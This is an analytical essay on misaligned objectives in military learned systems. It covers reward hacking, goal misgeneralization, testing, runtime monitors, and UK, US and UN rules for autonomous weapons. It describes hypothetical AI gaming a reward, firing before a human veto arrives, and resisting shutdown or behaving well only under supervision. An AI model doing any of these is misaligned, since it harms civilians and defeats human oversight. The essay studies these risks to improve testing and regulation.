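The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If its developers are rewarded only for catching attacks, training will heavily penalise misses and tend to produce more false alarms, possibly until the detector is unusable. If it took 1,000 samples a day and gave a false alarm on 2% of them, soldiers would have to put on their masks 20 times a day, and many would presumably stop bothering.

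Measuring the real outcome is often slow or expensive, which is usually why designers used a proxy. The measurement is also hard to keep independent. If engineers train 50 policies and choose the one with the fewest hits in the outcome test, they have started to optimise for that test too, and they need a new test to check the policy they chose.

An outcome score can be as incomplete as a reward, and it cannot reveal a wrong goal that leads to the right outcome in every test scene.

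### Searching for high scores that experts reject

Testers can look for gaming without knowing what form it will take. They run the policy many times, choose the episodes with the highest reward, and ask experts whether they approve of the behavior. Suppose an exploit occurs in one episode in 1,000. Experts who watch 200 random episodes have an 18% chance of seeing it. But 100,000 simulated episodes should contain about 100 examples, and if the exploit earns more reward than ordinary play, nearly all of them will be among the top 200.

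A program can search for a learned system's worst behaviour by using the result of each test to choose the next, and the Department of Defense recommends this kind of search. Traditional test plans cover a limited number of conditions, on the assumption that performance changes smoothly between them. This assumption is reasonable for most physical systems, but a learned system can do well in two similar conditions and fail badly in one that lies between them.

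The search needs a simulator accurate enough for the results to be meaningful, and expert time is limited. Watching 200 five-minute episodes takes about 17 hours, and the experts would ideally repeat this after each round of retraining.

Experts can miss an exploit that looks like skill, such as firing before a veto arrives. To find a misgeneralized goal, testers would have to look for scenes in which a capable policy scores much worse than it could, rather than the highest-scoring episodes, in which the wrong goal does no harm.

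### From the simulator to the range

Flying a real aircraft against a real target exposes behaviour that depends on a flaw in the simulator. For example, a policy that had learned to exploit impossible aerodynamics would fail quickly. Flight tests also show whether a policy can cope with noisy sensors and radio delays.

Live trials are few. Even if all 27 of the sensor-guided intercepts that Lockheed Martin reported in 2026 were independent successes, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 11%, with 95% confidence. To run more trials, armies combine real aircraft with simulated ones, some controlled by people and others by computers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this "live, virtual, and constructive" testing, among other methods. But any simulated part can bring back the flaws that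 the live test was supposed to avoid.

A test range also has its own regularities. Officers clear it of civilians, and crews put targets where cameras can see them. A drone that attacked anything on a dirt road would score perfectly on a range where the army had put only targets on the roads.

JSP 936 requires UK teams to analyse the differences between the test system and the one they will use, including differences in computing hardware. Hardware can affect the results. When Pope and colleagues changed the graphics processor, their dogfighting agent lost some simulated fights it had previously won.

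Engineers can use runtime assurance to guard against failures that testing misses. A monitor checks the learned system during use and hands control to a simpler, more dependable one when it detects a possible problem. The monitor might check whether the current input resembles the training data. This could catch a network that fails in unfamiliar fog, but it would be less useful for a school bus on a dirt road, because that scene looks much like the training footage. A fixed rule against attacking in a marked area would work in both cases.

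### What official guidance asks for

The Pentagon's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes detecting and diagnosing reward hacking as a key task when testing systems trained by reinforcement learning. It compares the problem to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. It also advises testers to find out early how susceptible a design is to reward hacking.

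The guidebook's advice is brief and not binding, and the department left a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to a later edition. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a set of slides about the guidebook, places guidebooks in a separate tier from the instructions and manuals that set requirements.

The manual on operational testing sets requirements, but it does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The Department of Defense plans to update it when test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore does not cover a policy trained like those that flew the X-62A, and testers do not have to follow the document that recommends looking for reward hacking. An autonomous weapon that used such a policy would still come under Directive 3000.09, which more broadly requires an analysis of unanticipated behaviour.

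The manual is more useful for image recognisers. The withheld test data must include examples unlike those in training. The manual suggests judging a test by how much its data differ from the training data and whether combinations of features found in real operations are missing. The second check could reveal that there were no pictures of trucks in fields, provided somebody had recorded the type of ground. Testers must also consider how often a system "performed unintended tasks", which is close to the idea of a misaligned objective. But the manual does not mention reward hacking or explain how to identify an unintended goal.

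The later guidebook on autonomous systems has sections on automated searches for outliers and on domain randomization, in which a program varies the simulated scenes. Its summary warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete or poorly defined, which is how a reward becomes open to gaming. Neither the summary nor the table of contents mentions reward hacking.

JSP 936 covers more kinds of learning than the American manual, including reinforcement learning in autonomous systems. The Ministry of Defence calls Part 1 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. When a system learns a required behaviour, developers must show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. That wording would cover a reward that defeats its own purpose. Developers should also justify the performance measures they optimise,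 but in JSP 936 "should" indicates good practice and only "must" is compulsory.

The policy never mentions reward hacking or misaligned goals. Its closest description of a shortcut is a warning that AI can "cue on different features of the data than a human", but this appears in a paragraph about synthetic data. The advice in another paragraph could leave a shortcut undetected. When developers split one dataset into training, test and verification data, the Ministry of Defence says they should check that each part has the same characteristics as the original. If every truck in the original was on a dirt road, every truck in the verification data will be too. Collecting verification data separately would reduce this problem, but the policy recommends it only "where possible".

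The public cannot check whether Part 2 of JSP 936, the more detailed British guidance, fills the gap. It is not generally available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military AI ethics tool developed with a government defence laboratory. Practice may also lag behind the published guidance. The European Defence Agency warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets, in environments isolated from the real world.

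### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. The article is a single sentence that prescribes no test and does not mention reward hacking or unintended goals.

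A misaligned goal could still affect the outcome of a review. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and a lawyer who knew that a drone steered towards dirt roads might well decide that it was such a weapon. The lawyer would have no reason to decide this after seeing only a perfect score on 1,000 images. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, argues that developers and certification authorities need systems to be explainable in order to scrutinise them, but that people cannot follow the workings of a deep neural network with tens of millions of parameters. Legal reviewers will therefore probably depend on the testers' choice of scenes.

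Article 36 also doesn't specify whether a weapon with retrained weights counts as new. Retraining can remove one shortcut and introduce another while the airframe, warhead and operating manual stay the same. JSP 936 requires developers to test both old and new behaviour after such an update. Lawyers could use the results as evidence in a second review if their government decided one was necessary.

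## Does machine learning add a distinct kind of weapon failure?

Weapons were hitting the wrong people long before anyone trained one, so it takes some argument to show that machine learning adds a new kind of failure. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Training selects whatever behaviour does best on a proxy.
2. That behaviour can be competent at something the designers did not want.
3. Every copy of the weapon shares the failure, which may get worse as systems become more capable.
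4. Such failures therefore call for different treatment from malfunctions.

Each premise faces an obvious objection, and some of the objections succeed.

### Written proxies and learned ones

Pursuing a proxy is not unique to learned systems, since people also build proxies into weapons by hand. The T5 torpedo steered for the loudest noise, and a land mine responds to weight, whoever is standing on it. People also game measures when no machine is involved, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites examples from economics, education and healthcare.

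The best reply is that nobody wrote the learned rule, so nobody can review it as they would a written requirement. A reviewer who reads "attack any moving vehicle longer than six metres" can ask about buses before the drone flies. The T5's designers knew that their torpedo would follow noise, so they could take precautions. But if a drone has learned to attack whatever is on a dirt road, no document contains that rule, and engineers who don't know about it cannot take precautions against it.

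This reply works better for goal misgeneralization than for specification gaming, where a person wrote the reward and others can read it. Hadshar describes a healthcare screening system, in use in 2019, whose developers trained it to predict what patients would cost. Less money was spent on treating Black patients because they had unequal access to care, so the system rated them less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Anyone who read the requirement could have asked whether cost is a fair measure of sickness, without looking inside the system. Reviewers of the missile battery could likewise read "1 point per intercept", although they would still have to imagine a policy that lets the raid come close.

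In goal misgeneralization, training produces the wrong goal even though the reward is right, so inspecting the reward doesn't reveal the fault. This makes it a more novel failure than specification gaming, but the evidence for it is weaker. Hadshar considers specification gaming well established and calls the examples of goal misgeneralization sparse, open to interpretation and not in themselves harmful. Her review dates from 2023, and the six researchers she interviewed all worked on existential risk from AI. Later work on mazes, robot arms and radar images has added examples, but none from a weapon in service.

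Whether people can read a rule also doesn't depend only on whether it was written or learned. Engineers can train a small decision tree and read every test in it. People can also write software so complicated that nobody knows what it will do, as the Navy found with its dummy missile. An investigator could still find the rule in that software, whereas the road-finding drone contains only weights.

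### Recognisers that plan nothing

Most learned parts in today's weapons only recognise targets and don't plan. But when one mislabels an object, the steering software follows that label, and the weapon as a whole competently pursues the wrong object. Such weapons may therefore still have misaligned objectives, though not the most frightening kinds, which would require planning.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists nine risks, including reward hacking, goal misgeneralization, resistance to being switched off, and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only under supervision. A network that draws boxes around trucks can't resist being switched off, because none of its outputs affects the switch. It can still rely on a shortcut, and its accuracy can decline during a long war as uniforms and surroundings change. Colijn and Podar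 call this capability failure "degradation".

A policy trained by reward to fly an aircraft could do more than a recogniser, because its actions affect what happens next. An agent that plans with a language model could do even more. The second premise is therefore true of current recognisers in a limited sense, and its importance depends on what other systems armies train.

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Eckersley (2018) describes reward hacking as a problem for reinforcement learning. He has separate worries about classifiers: an enemy can fool them with markings on an object, they behave unpredictably when shown something new, and they usually estimate their own certainty badly. He advises armies to keep machine learning out of target selection and fire control for the near future. An army could accept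 that advice without deciding whether a classifier can have a goal.

### One flaw in a hundred munitions

If an army launches 100 munitions on a mission, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault, one will fail on average. If the munitions instead have no individual faults but share a learned flaw that some condition triggers on 1% of missions, the average is the same, but all 100 fail on those missions and none fail on the others.

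| | Average failures | Chance that none fails | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% faults | 1 | 37% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |
| One shared flaw, triggered on 1% of missions | 1 | 99% | 1% |

If n munitions each have a failure probability of p, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(np(1 − p)) when they fail independently and n√(p(1 − p)) when they all fail together. Here that is about 1 munition for independent failures and about 10 for shared failures.

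Whether munitions fail independently affects what a commander can do about failures. If each munition has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the faults are independent, sending two at a target instead of one cuts the chance that every munition fails from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If both carry the same flaw, and the same condition triggers it in both, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

But copies of a weapon also share ordinary software faults, such as a mistyped line of code. The broad criteria that led a Patriot battery to mistake a Tornado jet for a missile were presumably in other batteries as well. Learned and hand-written faults therefore both differ from a jammed rudder in being shared, but this doesn't distinguish them from each other.

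Paul Scharre's 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, for the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives reasons to worry about autonomous weapons whether or not they use machine learning. Scharre worried about how much damage an autonomous weapon could do before people regained control of it, and that many weapons of the same type could fail at once. The possible causes he considered include malfunctions, coding errors, hacking and unexpected interactions with the environment. If twenty launchers each fired at the wrong kind of target every two minutes, and commanders needed ten minutes to notice and stop them, the launchers would fire 100 times. Crews who had to approve each shot might make mistakes too, but twenty crews would be less likely to make the same one.

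A shared flaw also needs a shared trigger to cause a mass failure. If the 100 munitions fly to 100 unrelated places, each with its own 1% chance of meeting the triggering condition, the failures follow the same pattern as independent faults. The danger is greatest when all the munitions meet the same weather or terrain, or when an enemy triggers the flaw. Eckersley warns that somebody who works out how to hack one automated weapon may be able to take control of every weapon with the same code. An enemy could exploit a learned flaw without any hacking. If it discovered that drones attacked whatever was on a dirt road, it could plough a track across an empty field and put a decoy on it. The Allies did much the same to the T5 with their noisemakers, so this danger isn't new either.

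The claim that such failures get worse with capability distinguishes learned systems a little better. Hadshar reports that in experiments by Pan and colleagues with misspecified rewards, more capable agents departed further from the intended goal, sometimes suddenly. Better hardware can also make a written proxy more dangerous, since a T5 with better microphones would have been better at finding its own submarine. But it would still have followed the same rule, whereas a more capable learner can find an exploit that a weaker one never tried, even if no one changes the reward.

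Greater capability doesn't always make these failures worse. Prior training on photographs made one radar network both more accurate and less dependent on the ground around the vehicle. Greater capability therefore seems more worrying when the reward is wrong than when the training images contain a misleading cue.

### Different treatment from what?

Even if all the premises hold, it follows only that misaligned objectives need different treatment from malfunctions. The same is true of design errors. For example, better maintenance wouldn't have narrowed Patriot's criteria.

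Sceptics can therefore say that a misaligned objective is an ordinary engineering error made at an earlier stage. Someone chose the wrong reward or the wrong training images, much as someone might write the wrong requirement. Major General Simpson took roughly this view of the Air Force's missile-finding program when he blamed the people who supplied its training data. Leveson's account of accidents also supports the sceptics, because it already covers systems that cause harm even though every component works.

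Rudner and Toner's 2021 primer on specification, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers some support to the other side. Its series treats specification, getting a system to do what its designers mean, separately from robustness, keeping it working in unfamiliar conditions. Colijn and Podar cite the primer in discussing specification gaming. But the primer is about machine learning in general, and a wrong requirement in hand-written software could be a specification problem too.

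The sceptics are right that people are responsible for the training material they chose, but the sceptics are less convincing about repair. An engineer who finds the six-metre rule can change one line and work out which other parts of the program depend on it. If a network relies on roads, the engineer has to change the training images and retrain it, which can alter how it responds to every scene. After retraining, the earlier test results no longer fully apply.

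Reviewers can also find a design error by reading the design, whereas a learned rule usually shows up only in tests that happen to include the right scene. These differences justify a separate category for engineers and investigators. They exist only because nobody wrote the rule, since hand-written software can have all the other features in the argument.

### The gunfire and aid-convoy scenarios

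Colijn and Podar illustrate the risks they describe with short invented scenarios. In the reward hacking scenario, a system has to reduce the enemy's presence in a conflict zone by minimising the gunfire it detects. It starts attacking other sources of loud noise, such as building sites and fireworks.

Whether this is specification gaming depends on what the detector counts. Suppose it counts every bang, and in one night it records 20 gunshots, 30 bangs from a building site and 10 fireworks. Destroying every enemy position would cut the count from 60 to 40, while destroying the building site would cut it to 30. Attacking the builders would be specification gaming, because it would earn the system a better score while defeating the purpose of the objective.

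If the detector counted only gunfire, destroying the building site would leave the count at 20, and the system would gain nothing. A system that attacked the site anyway would be mistaken about the source of the noise. Colijn and Podar write that the system interprets these noises as potential threats, which sounds more like this second case. But they also write that it equates less noise with a weaker enemy, which sounds like the first. Their description doesn't give enough detail about the detector to classify the scenario.

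The scenario does not require learning either. If a programmer wrote the rule "attack the loudest noise", the same builders would die because of a design error. A system that had really learned to game the count might also do something stranger, such as destroying its own microphones, which would bring the count to zero.

In Colijn and Podar's scenario for goal misgeneralization, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements starts tracking aid convoys, which it treats as suspicious. This diverts resources and disrupts the aid, although the drone doesn't attack anyone. The scenario doesn't establish goal misgeneralization, because Colijn and Podar don't describe the drone's training or say whether the feedback was correct or whether the drone can tell an aid truck from an armed one. A drone that raised many false alarms would also fit the description, and that would be a capability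 failure.

The scenario would meet Shah and colleagues' definition if it included the training history of the patrol drone that learned to follow columns and a camera good enough to show guns. It is therefore compatible with goal misgeneralization but not a clear example of it.

Both scenarios are invented, and Colijn and Podar don't present them as real events, so they aren't evidence that such failures happen. The paper's conclusion that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons is too strong for invented cases to support. The scenarios are more useful for showing how easily a description of the harm can leave out the facts that identify its cause.

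### Does a wrong objective make a weapon autonomous?

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on what it does without a person, not on its objective. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. A drone that searches a district for trucks and attacks them by itself is autonomous, and it would still be autonomous if training had taught it to look for roads instead.

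The objective changes what the weapon decides, as well as how often it is right. For example, two drones might each choose the wrong target 2% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other attacks every aid convoy it meets, and aid convoys make up 2% of the vehicle groups in the area. Error rates alone wouldn't reveal this difference to a commander, but a commander who knew the second drone's rule could keep it away from roads that convoys use. No such restriction would help with the first drone.

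The objective could affect whether a borderline weapon counts as autonomous. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a truck and releases the controls, and a learned tracker then regularly switches to whichever nearby vehicle looks most like the trucks in its training footage. The army bought the drone to attack targets a person has selected, but the drone is selecting targets itself. A missile with a damaged sensor may also hit something nobody chose, but few people would call it autonomous for that reason. The case for calling the drone autonomous is stronger because its tracker consistently picks out one kind of object and follows it.

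The answer depends on whether an unintended capability counts. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair of the UN group discussing these weapons said on 4 September 2026 that the group's working characterization depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its primary function or intended purpose. Taken literally, that would include a tracker that had learned to choose targets, but the chair was explaining why the group had rejected definitions based on purpose and probably did not have learned flaws in mind.

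The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system picks targets. Four trucks that an officer has identified would be a specific group, whereas "trucks on this road" would be a category. If officers sent a drone after the four trucks, but it had learned to attack anything on the road, it would in practice be picking targets from a category that no officer had chosen.

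Whether a law covers a weapon can depend more on the law's wording than on the weapon's training objective. A US Senate bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, where the UN draft uses "and" instead of "or". The bill may therefore cover even a well-trained drone that flies itself the last 500 metres to a target chosen by its pilot.

### The distinction in the UN talks

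States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on the possible contents of an agreement. The group's draft as of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), mentions neither malfunctions nor misaligned objectives.

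Several of the draft's provisions would still affect such weapons. It prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. This is hard to apply to a learned goal, because a drone that always attacks vehicles on dirt roads is very predictable once somebody knows that it does so. The provision could restrict the drone until someone discovered its rule. After that, the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets would be the more relevant constraint.

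Another provision directs states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. This wouldn't help with a weapon that had already learned the wrong goal before launch. The draft comes closest to describing a shortcut when it recommends preventing and reducing "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". It also recommends testing with realistic simulations and reviewing modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. Retraining could count as such a modification.

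The July 2026 version added more about how learned systems work. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a paragraph in that version requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Of these, explainability is the most relevant to the problem of a rule that nobody wrote. Reliability alone would not distinguish between the two drones that are each wrong 2% of the time.

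States disagreed about these words at the group's last session. Automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record Australia and Singapore asking for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, and that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing a system's data and decision logic. It preferred to refer only to explainability. Mexico argued for realistic tests partly because of possible algorithmic bias, and Ukraine wanted measures against bias to be required rather than recommended. In these exchanges, the delegates treated bias and unpredictability as problems to reduce, and did not distinguish a system that has learned the wrong goal from one that performs badly.

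The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made major late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Some of the wording that the ICRC supported in July may therefore not have survived.

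The treaty's review conference in November 2026 did not settle the matter. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that it gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The reported mandate covers procedure and doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. The ICRC called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would also apply regardless of what made a weapon unpredictable.

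States may be reluctant to write about a weapon's goals. In its 2019 guiding principles, the group warned against anthropomorphising these weapons, as the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes. But a treaty could describe a misaligned objective purely in terms of behaviour, as Shah and colleagues do.

Colijn and Podar want governments to regulate the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes, while much of the UN draft concerns effects. A focus on effects makes sense for a prohibition, because the passengers on a bus are in the same danger whether a programmer or a training run put the wrong rule into the drone. The cause matters more for the draft's provision on incidents, which would require states to investigate possible violations of humanitarian law and take appropriate action.
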